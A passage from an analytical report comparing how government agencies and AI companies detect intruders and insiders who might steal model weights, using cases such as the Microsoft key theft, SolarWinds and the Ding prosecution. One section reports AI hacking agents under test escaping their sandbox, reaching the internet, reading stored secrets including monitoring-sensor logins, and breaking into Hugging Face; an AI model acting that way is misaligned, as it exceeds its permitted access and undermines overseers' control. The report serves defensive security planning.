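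These audits show that many civilian agencies fall short of the government's own minimum, which is well below what a top state attacker would test. They do not show that companies do better, because no public auditor examines Google or OpenAI this way. Microsoft's weaknesses became public in comparable detail because the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the company after the 2023 theft. The Homeland Security Department dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

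## Who notices an intruder, and how fast

Even an organisation that passes its audits will sometimes let an intruder in. The damage depends partly on dwell time, how long the intruder stays inside before anyone notices. Someone who breaks into an AI developer's network still has to find the model weights, get permission to read them and copy a very large file. Each step takes time, so a defender who notices soon enough can stop the theft.

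### How defenders detect intruders

Computers record events such as logins, opened files and connections to other machines, and most detection relies on these records, called logs. A log is useful only if the organisation collects it, keeps it long enough and examines it. Intruders who control a machine can also delete or alter the logs on it, so careful organisations immediately send copies to a separate system.

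The simplest way to examine logs is to compare them with a list of signs of known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that hackers have used before. This method works against criminals who reuse the same tools on many victims. But a sign gets onto the list only after someone has caught the attack it came from. Hackers can also change a malicious program slightly so that it no longer matches, and a top state attacker has the resources to write a new one for a single target.

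Defenders can also model normal behaviour and look for departures from it. Such a model might flag an account that suddenly reads hundreds of files it has never opened before, whatever tool the intruder is using. The drawback is false alarms. If a company's systems record 10 million events a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 100,000, the security staff get 100 false alarms a day, and an alert about a real intrusion would look much like the rest. A less sensitive rule saves them work but is more likely to miss a careful intruder.

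Some organisations also employ threat hunters, who search the logs without waiting for an alarm and assume an intruder may already be inside. A person can notice that several events make no sense together, or phone an employee and ask whether a login was theirs.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key are first known to have used it to read email on 15 May 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that they got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Their victims included the Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and officials preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

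The State Department noticed first, on 15 June. It had paid extra for a Microsoft service that logged each time someone opened items in a mailbox. Its security staff used this log to list the programs that normally read the department's email, and wrote a rule, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when something departed from the pattern. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated the new alerts and contacted Microsoft the next day.

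Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had infected staff devices or stolen ordinary logins. It took ten days to discover that they were using login tokens its systems had never issued. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have caught the intrusion without help if it had checked for tokens that did not match the way it generates them. After Microsoft disabled the key, any further use of it had to be malicious, which made the hackers much easier to track.

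The Commerce Department had not bought the extra log. Microsoft told the department about the break-in on 23 June and at first said the hackers had taken data two days earlier, but later records showed that they had been in since at least 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce but could not supply the earlier logs because it had never collected them. British victims had the same problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also spent two days gathering victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice pointed to the wrong method of attack.

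Warning the victims was also slow. Microsoft's contracts and the law limited what it could tell the government about its customers. The FBI received a list of affected accounts on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. Some people mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. The FBI told him a month later that hackers had read his email.

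Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the theft had happened, and it lacked the logs to find out. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

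This case is good evidence that a civilian agency can detect intruders better than one of the largest technology companies, but weaker evidence about agencies in general. The Commerce Department missed the same hackers, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail even if they had it. Most of Microsoft's customers also could not see the attack because Microsoft charged extra for this kind of log, though it had recently stopped doing so when the Board reported.

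The theft of model weights would be harder to detect this way. The hackers had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's systems, which exposed them. A thief can run stolen weights on their own computers, which the developer's logs don't cover, so the developer's best chance of noticing the theft is while the thief is still inside its network.

### SolarWinds

Three years earlier, a company detected an intrusion that federal agencies had missed. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds software that many large organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates from March 2020 onwards, but the hackers explored only a small fraction of those customers' networks. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims.

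The government had spent billions of dollars on Einstein, a system that monitors traffic in and out of civilian agencies. It mainly looked for known signs of attack, and nobody had seen this code before. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the campaign in December 2020. Its staff followed up an alert that someone had registered a new phone for an employee's logins, and the employee said the phone wasn't theirs. They traced the intrusion to Orion and published their findings, which let the other victims start looking for intruders.

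But the Justice Department had seen a clue before FireEye did. Wired reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and consulted Microsoft. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their software and found none. An agency had spotted the intrusion more than six months early, but some of the industry's most respected investigators failed to grasp what it meant.

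Neither sector did well as a whole in either campaign. Each time, a small team that knew what normal logins or email traffic looked like caught the intruders by pursuing an alert it could easily have dismissed.

### Two tests by CISA

Records of real break-ins include only the ones that somebody eventually found. A test attack avoids this problem because the attackers can report everything they did. In 2023 a CISA red team imitated a foreign state's hackers and attacked a large civilian agency without warning the staff who defended its network. The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately by tricking an employee with an email. It took control of the agency's main network, reached some of the agency's most valuable systems and crossed into another agency's network.

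Soon after using the unpatched flaw, the red team told a few trusted officials about the flaw. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not thoroughly investigate the servers. After meeting its first goals, the team began using a wider range of tools, many less sophisticated, to get noticed. Five months after the test began, the security staff still did not seem to be investigating, so CISA told them about the test.

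The agency's security software had caught several of the red team's tools, including one from the first deceptive email, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on their servers without telling the security team. A faulty red team program sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days and moved others into storage where nobody analysed them. Staff also did not monitor one type of internet traffic because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it.

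When the defenders did find one of the team's programs, they wrote a rule to recognise it. The rule caught several similar copies but none of the other six kinds of remote-control software the team was using. The defenders were used to catching their own testers, whose methods were familiar.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in 2024, describes a red team's test of a critical infrastructure operator, which CISA did not name or identify as a private company. The team got in through access that an earlier, authorised security tester had left on a web server. The operator's security staff had warned managers about outdated software on the server, but the managers had accepted the risk. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled the system that manages accounts across the operator's Windows network.

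This time the defenders noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual hours and for unusually long sessions, the kind of change a model of normal behaviour can catch. Over several weeks they cut off the team's access until it had a foothold on only four machines. But the team worked largely unseen on the Windows side, and nobody read an alert about its first deceptive email.

The tests differed too much to give a fair comparison of the two organisations.

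| | Civilian agency, 2023 | Infrastructure operator, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the test | CISA, without notice to the defenders | The operator asked for it |
| Length | About eight months, the last three spent working with the defenders | About three months |
| Early warning from CISA | Trusted officials heard about the unpatched flaw | An official notice described the flaw and the way in |
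| Response | Slow patch, limited investigation | Hunt for intruders, formal incident declared a week after the web page came down |
| How the contest ended | CISA told the security staff after five months | The defenders agreed to watch without blocking, so that the test could continue |

The operator made better use of its warning, but it also got a clearer one, and it had asked for the test. Its defenders might never have begun their hunt without the warning. CISA says its red teams usually take over the system that controls a network's accounts, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly. That judgement covers its tests in general and reflects well on neither sector.

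In one exercise at the operator, the red team tried to send out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data, and a filter probably blocked it. The team tried again in 100-megabyte pieces and succeeded. Staff blocked the destination hours later. A limit on the size of each transfer is therefore a poor defence for model weights, because a thief can send many small pieces. A limit on the total rate, like the hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard, doesn't have this weakness.

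### How long intruders stay

*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, now part of Google, investigated in 2025. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Spies went undetected for much longer, with a median of 122 days. So did North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, a stealthy program that hackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Ordinary security software often can't run on such equipment, so defenders see little of what happens on it.

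Victims detected 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. Outsiders told them about 34 percent, and the attackers told them about the remaining 14 percent, often to demand a ransom. The median dwell time was nine days when the victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them.

These figures combine agencies and companies, so they do not show which side notices intruders sooner. Technology was the industry Mandiant investigated most often in 2025, ahead of finance. This could mean that hackers attack technology companies more, or that those companies are more willing to pay for an investigation.

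The true dwell times are probably longer, because the figures leave out intruders nobody has found. Mandiant also notes that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so an investigator who arrives a year after the break-in may be unable to establish how it began. In the Microsoft case, the Board heard that the hackers may have been reading email before 15 May, but the standard logs went back only 30 days.

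Dwell time also determines how tightly a developer has to limit outgoing data. A thief who can send *C* bytes a second for *T* seconds before someone notices gets *C* × *T* bytes, and this has to be less than the size of the weights. For weights of two terabytes, the cap must be below these rates:

| Time before anyone notices | Highest safe rate for outgoing data |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Mandiant's median) | about 1.7 megabytes a second |
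| 122 days (median for spies) | about 190 kilobytes a second |
| 393 days (Brickstorm average) | about 59 kilobytes a second |

A developer that halves its detection time can therefore double the cap for the same protection. In practice it should set the cap well below these figures, because half of all intruders stay longer than the median. The civilian agency in CISA's test failed to notice 8 gigabytes leaving its network in an afternoon. At that rate, a thief would need 250 afternoons to take two terabytes, so even poor detection leaves some time to react if the outgoing connection is slow. Without a cap, a thief with an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit a second could take the same amount in under five hours.

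### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and two summaries of the companies' accounts, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

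| Date in 2026 | Who noticed, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, but the leaders handling it do not know about the message board's significance |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
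| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI asks whether the breach affects it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel stolen logins it has found, learns that they are already cancelled, and realises that its own agents were the attackers |
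| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after the agents reached its production systems. It uses AI models to sort alerts, and discovered the break-in by connecting several of those alerts. The agents spread through its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests staff were alerted more slowly during this attack.

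The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so it switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A defender that depends on a rival's or supplier's model could lose time the same way during an attack.

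OpenAI had a much better chance to notice early, since the agents were its own and ran on its own machines. Almost eight weeks passed between its team's first sighting of strange behaviour and the alert that led it to stop the tests. As in CISA's test of the civilian agency, some staff had seen strange behaviour, but the people responsible for security did not understand it or hear about it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including logins for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such logins might be able to interfere with the alarms.

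Hugging Face's quick response is limited evidence of how quickly it would notice a spy. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and so many failures leave a lot of evidence. A patient intelligence service would probably take far fewer actions and could wait months between them. OpenAI's slowness is more worrying, because its noisy agents should have been easier to catch than a careful thief. But the agents were running under reduced safeguards on research systems, so the case does not show how closely OpenAI watches the systems that hold its most valuable models.

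Companies detected the attack in this case. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, but according to the published timelines, the two companies discovered who was behind it by talking to each other.

### What the NSA sees and what a cloud company sees

An intelligence service can sometimes watch hackers on their own computers and see things that the target's logs can't show. In 2018, for example, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had entered a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and could use a security camera to see people arriving at the group's office. When the group attacked the State Department, the Dutch warned the Americans, who used the information to help drive it out.

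Such access is valuable but patchy. Western governments link the same group to the Russian service behind the SolarWinds campaign, and there is no public sign that any intelligence agency anticipated that campaign. The law also limits the NSA's monitoring of networks inside the United States, and hackers exploit this. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers working from American servers were in a blind spot.

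The hackers who stole Microsoft's key rented a server from an American company. Five days after the State Department alerted Microsoft, the government used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk, which helped the department find another compromised account. A victim cannot do this, but investigators still needed a lead to know which server to ask for.

A cloud company can see every customer's activity on its service. After one tip from the State Department, Microsoft found 21 more victim organisations, most of which nobody else could have identified. The Board reports that CISA reproduced the way the hackers read email but could not reproduce the forged logins, because it didn't have the stolen key. CISA also had to ask Microsoft for details, because the company was reluctant to share what it knew until it was surer of the cause.

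But a customer knows its own habits better than the cloud company does. The State Department caught the hackers because it knew which programs normally opened its officials' mail. Similarly, an AI developer that rents its computers can tell whether a researcher had any reason to read the weights that day, while the cloud company might notice unusual traffic leaving a building. To catch a quiet thief, the two may need to compare logs before anything has obviously gone wrong.

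The NSA cannot replace either of them during the theft, because the evidence is in private logs. It could help earlier, by warning that a foreign service is preparing an attack, or afterwards, by finding signs abroad that the service has the model. Finding those signs matters most when everyone missed the theft at the time, since the developer's own systems may never reveal it. An agency that learned of such a theft from a secret source would have to decide whether to tell the developer and risk losing the source.

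## Insiders: security clearances against company controls

Login keys and network checks do little to stop an employee who already has permission to open a file. Governments investigate people before trusting them with secrets and can imprison those who betray that trust. Companies can find out much less about their staff, so they depend more on limiting what any one person can do alone.

### What a clearance involves

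An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a form covering up to ten years of homes and jobs, along with relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials weigh the results against thirteen published guidelines, which include foreign influence, financial trouble and careless handling of protected information. Normally only citizens can get a clearance, but a foreigner with a rare skill can get limited access to material below Top Secret.

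The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies add a polygraph test, which measures physical signs of stress during questioning. Clearance holders must sign a lifelong secrecy agreement and report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. Automated checks of criminal, credit and other records have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years. Leaking national defence secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and passing them to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty. Even with a clearance, people are supposed to see only what their job requires.

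### What a company can do

Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, though they may test someone they reasonably suspect of a specific theft. With an applicant's written consent, a company can buy criminal and credit reports, but it can't get bank or phone records. Immigration law bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

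Companies have much more freedom to control the use of their own computers. One control is two-person approval, which stops anyone from reading or copying the weights without a second person's agreement. Suppose that one employee in 500 secretly works for a foreign service. If the system picks the approver at random, a spy who asks for access has a 1 in 500 chance of getting an accomplice. If the spy can choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one is an accomplice rises to about 4 percent. The calculation assumes that the service didn't deliberately place its people together, and that honest approvers read what they approve.

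A company can also limit each person's access to what their work requires, which reduces the number of people who could steal an asset and the amount each could take. Alerts about bulk copying help guard against theft by those who still have access.

### What cleared staff took

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House intelligence committee estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, beginning in the summer of 2012. A company called USIS had reinvestigated him in 2011, and the inspector general responsible for background checks told senators that it may not have done this properly. But even a thorough check in 2011 might have found nothing, because he had not yet started copying documents.

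Access controls had a better chance of stopping Snowden. An administrator could move large numbers of files without anyone else's approval, and The New York Times reported that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the NSA's newer monitoring software. The NSA also told Congress that a colleague had typed his own password into Snowden's computer. After the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA still had not done enough to reduce the number of people with special access.

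Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In April 2016 he copied a large store of them, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. His managers had already taken away his administrator rights because he abused them, but according to prosecutors he kept a secret administrator session open and used it for the theft. If his managers had ended every open session when they removed his rights, they would probably have stopped him.

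The CIA's internal review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, described shared administrator passwords and no effective control over removable drives. The agency did not know about the loss until WikiLeaks published the files, because the system did not monitor users' activity or keep good records of server activity. The reviewers wrote that, had a foreign state taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss." They could only estimate that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes had been stolen. The upper figure is 17 times the size of a two-terabyte set of model weights.

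Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit and posted secret documents in online chat groups. Police had once refused him a firearms permit because of threatening remarks he made at school, so the officials who cleared him either missed this warning or excused it. His supervisors' later failures were worse. The Air Force's inspector general found that they had caught him several times taking notes on secret material or looking at intelligence unrelated to his work, and that some deliberately didn't report everything they knew, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. He needed access to the computers to do his job, but he didn't need to be able to read everything on them.

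The government also lost NSA hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published. Investigators have never said publicly whether an insider took them.

### How often cleared people betray secrets

Katherine Herbig, in a 2017 study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, counted 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 to 2015. Of these, 67 were from 1990 onwards, or about 2.6 a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. Dividing that number by 2.6 gives roughly one known offender a year for every 1.6 million clearance holders.

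The result is crude, because some of the 67 had no clearance and the number of holders changed over the period. The count also leaves out spies whom nobody caught. Aldrich Ames sold CIA secrets to Moscow for about nine years and passed two polygraphs in that time. The rate also doesn't carry over to a frontier developer, because its staff handle things that a foreign service badly wants and most clearance holders never do. Applied to a developer with 5,000 staff, it would predict one known offender in more than 300 years, which is not credible. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for companies, which can often dismiss a thief or settle a case privately.

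When spies are rare, most of the people a screening test flags are honest. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked through an example with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. If it were set to fail only about 40 honest employees, it would miss eight of the spies.

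### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company happened at Google, whose login controls are among the strongest. Linwei Ding joined in 2019 and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he was allowed to see confidential documents about it. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a private account on 21 May 2022 and had taken more than 1,000 a year later. Meanwhile, without telling Google, he was offered the post of chief technology officer at a Beijing start-up and then founded his own company in China.

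The indictment lists the controls he got past. Google logged file transfers, restricted these documents to people who needed them for their work, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Its systems were supposed to raise an alert if someone's badge and computer appeared in different places. Prosecutors had reason to describe these controls favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it.

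According to The Wire China's account of the trial, a Google security specialist testified that the way Ding copied the text removed the labels that Google's software used to recognise confidential material. Other testimony put the number of tracked uploads and downloads at six million a day. That volume does not fully explain why the software missed him, because a rule that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms a day, which a company of Google's size could investigate. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 documents within about three months. A simple count of how much each person was sending to a private account might have caught him even without the labels.

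Google noticed when Ding uploaded 66 files while in China in December 2023. An investigator questioned him by video and closed the case after Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at his California office. She told the court that staff often did this for one another after Google required them to return to the office. Google missed the mismatch between Ding's badge records and his whereabouts, which its location alert should have caught.

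About three weeks later someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his old activity and found the earlier uploads. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before his one-way flight to Beijing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, called Google's handling of the threat "horrific".

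A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The trade secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that Chhabria thought it was too low.

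Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone else, so the court record establishes a theft that Google missed for 19 months, but not a Chinese intelligence operation. When Ding was arrested in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that the case was probably "just the tip of the iceberg", which may be true but can't be proven from this case.

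| Person | Employer or host | Time from first known theft to discovery | What revealed it | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | NSA | About 11 months | Press reports | None, as he lives in Russia |
| Schulte | CIA | About 11 months | Publication by WikiLeaks | 40 years, partly for other crimes |
| Teixeira | Air National Guard | More than a year | Documents spreading online | 15 years |
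| Ding | Google | 19 months | Tip from outside | One year less a day |

In all four cases the owner learned the extent of the theft only after something happened outside its systems. The three who stole from the government published what they took, or shared it with people who did. Ding advertised his experience to investors. A spy who handed model weights to a foreign service would do neither, so these cases probably overstate how well agencies and companies discover insider theft.

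### Allegations at AI developers

Of these AI cases, only Google's has reached a verdict. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with trying to record conversations in an executive meeting room. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television on 30 September, and investigators think someone installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, but cameras allegedly recorded him checking behind the television on 5 October. Security officers found a similar device in a bag with his identity card.

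OpenAI dismissed him and said it had found no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer information. The complaint does not establish that the recorder captured anything useful or that anyone else directed him. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. Like Ding, he had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing cited in Constantin (2026), *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

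If prosecutors' allegations are true, OpenAI's physical security caught the device quickly, but an internal tool had made planning easier by letting Alfozan look up executives' calendars and locations. A company that restricts access to its models can still easily leave such information open to everyone.

Other disputes concern staff who move between rivals. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying in its security logs, but only after he had resigned. Apple and OpenAI are also in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files. These are allegations in civil suits, and a company that has lost a valuable engineer has an incentive to make them.

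### Would clearances help an AI developer?

A clearance requirement would have kept Ding away from Google's secrets, but only because he was not an American citizen. An investigation when he was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because he did not begin talking to a Chinese recruiter until August 2020. Continuous checks might have done better, since clearance holders must report foreign travel and outside jobs, and Ding spent five months in China from October 2022. But Google also required staff to report remote work from abroad, and he evaded that rule by having someone else swipe his badge. Better monitoring of his uploads would have exposed him without any checks on his life outside work.

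A citizenship rule would exclude many people. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied who wrote the papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 percent of the top researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become citizens, so the figure overstates how many would be ineligible. A developer that dismissed the rest would lose much of its research staff, and rivals abroad could hire them.

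According to Mint, several Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis, because China's government can put pressure on people through relatives who still live there. But the US government has struggled to separate spies from ordinary scientists. The Biden administration ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in 2022, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

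Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira were all American citizens, which shows that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty. Their cases don't show that nationality is irrelevant to risk, because the government gives clearances almost only to citizens, so nearly every cleared thief will be a citizen.

Clearances also take time. According to government figures, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average in late 2024. A developer that hires thousands of people a year can't keep them all idle for that long. It could avoid some of the delay by clearing only the people who handle its most valuable assets. Aschenbrenner, who favors intensive vetting, guessed in 2024 that perhaps dozens of people at each developer need the key details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access to them at the time.

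Supporters of clearances can fairly reply to the Ding case that vetting may discourage people who would otherwise try, and nobody can count thefts that never happened. The threat of prison is also much greater for state secrets. Schulte received 40 years and Teixeira 15, while Ding got less than one for taking material that prosecutors described as some of the most advanced AI technology in the world. The crimes were different, but an engineer with a tempting offer would notice the gap. Heavy penalties do less to deter someone who plans to leave the country first, as Snowden did.

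The government can also search private messages and bank accounts, which companies cannot. Google's logs showed what Ding did on his work laptop, but not his WeChat messages with a Chinese recruiter and business partner, which prosecutors later showed the jury. However, the FBI needs a reason to suspect someone before a court will allow such a search, and in Ding's case the first evidence came from an outside tip and Google's own logs. The FBI has little to start from when a developer's monitoring is poor.

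For most staff, the state can probably help most by giving companies a fast way to turn a suspicion into a lawful investigation. Full clearances make more sense for the few people who could copy the weights or approve someone else's request to do so. For everyone else, whatever their nationality, access limits and alerts about bulk copying protect more than clearances and cost less.

### Ideas that people carry in their heads

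Alerts about bulk copying can't protect a research idea, which a thief may take without accessing any files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

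RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, who treated human sources as the highest-priority threat. Even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as former employees who talk. RAND also found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. The transformer, for example, the design underlying today's language models, was simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

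Their main remedy is to divide research into compartments so that no one knows all of it. They set out five levels of protection for ideas, parallel to RAND's five for model weights.

| Level | Attackers it answers to | Measures aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with teams that need the idea, security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
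| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Two-person access, reporting of relationships, limits on foreign travel, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | Top state attackers | Cleared staff or equivalent vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compulsory holidays are an old banking precaution. Someone hiding a fraud or theft often has to be present to keep it hidden, so a colleague who covers their work may notice it. Staff with security clearances appear only at the top level, where the researchers call them a more direct defence against planted employees but "still imperfect".

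The experts agreed that insiders were a primary risk but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption. Even when information is strictly compartmentalized, each researcher knows some of it, and nobody can search a departing researcher's memory. California, where most leading American developers are based, enforces almost no agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still applies after someone leaves, but proving that a rival's new method came from a former employee's memory is much harder than finding 1,000 uploaded files.

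## Security staff, pay and money

Access limits and alerts about copying work only if skilled people design them and read the alerts. The US government has lost many of its security specialists since January 2025, and it pays the rest less than leading technology companies would.

### Losses at CISA and the NSA

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. That is a fall of 28 percent. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) puts the fall across the Homeland Security Department, to which CISA belongs, at only 1.6 percent over the year. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) gives a Democratic congressman's figure of roughly 2,200 CISA employees in November 2026. At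 a hearing that month, the Homeland Security secretary could not tell him the current number. In June the secretary had said that CISA needed 2,800.

In a November 2025 memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained, CISA's acting director wrote that about 40 percent of posts were vacant "across key mission areas". No reliable vacancy figure exists for the whole government. In 2025 GAO found that most of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed could not say accurately how many people worked on their computer systems and security, or how much those workers cost.

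The cuts removed some of the people an AI security programme would want. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the dismissed staff included members of CISA's red teams. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee says that a "lot of the best and brightest" have left. Moynihan offers an explanation in *Trauma, Not Dignity*. Most federal departures were resignations and retirements, which the government encouraged with months of paid leave. People with marketable skills could accept this offer most easily because they expected to find other work. He gives no data on the skills of those who left, but security engineers do have marketable skills.

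The administration has since changed course. In late November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even if all 600 are added to the congressman's figure of 2,200, CISA will only reach the secretary's figure of 2,800. But the president's 2027 budget proposal would abolish about 867 CISA posts and cut its funding by $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* puts the funding cut at around $700 million. The proposed cuts give engineers with other offers a reason to hesitate before joining CISA.

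The NSA lost a smaller share of its staff. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported in 2025 that the agency had been ordered to cut 8 percent of its civilian staff, who range from administrators to people who attack and defend networks. By December about 2,000 people had left, according to anonymous sources in Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is about 5 percent of the 39,000 civilian and military employees listed in a Maryland state document for 2024. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of those who left were security specialists. In September 2026 a former official told The Washington Post that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*.

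### Pay and hiring

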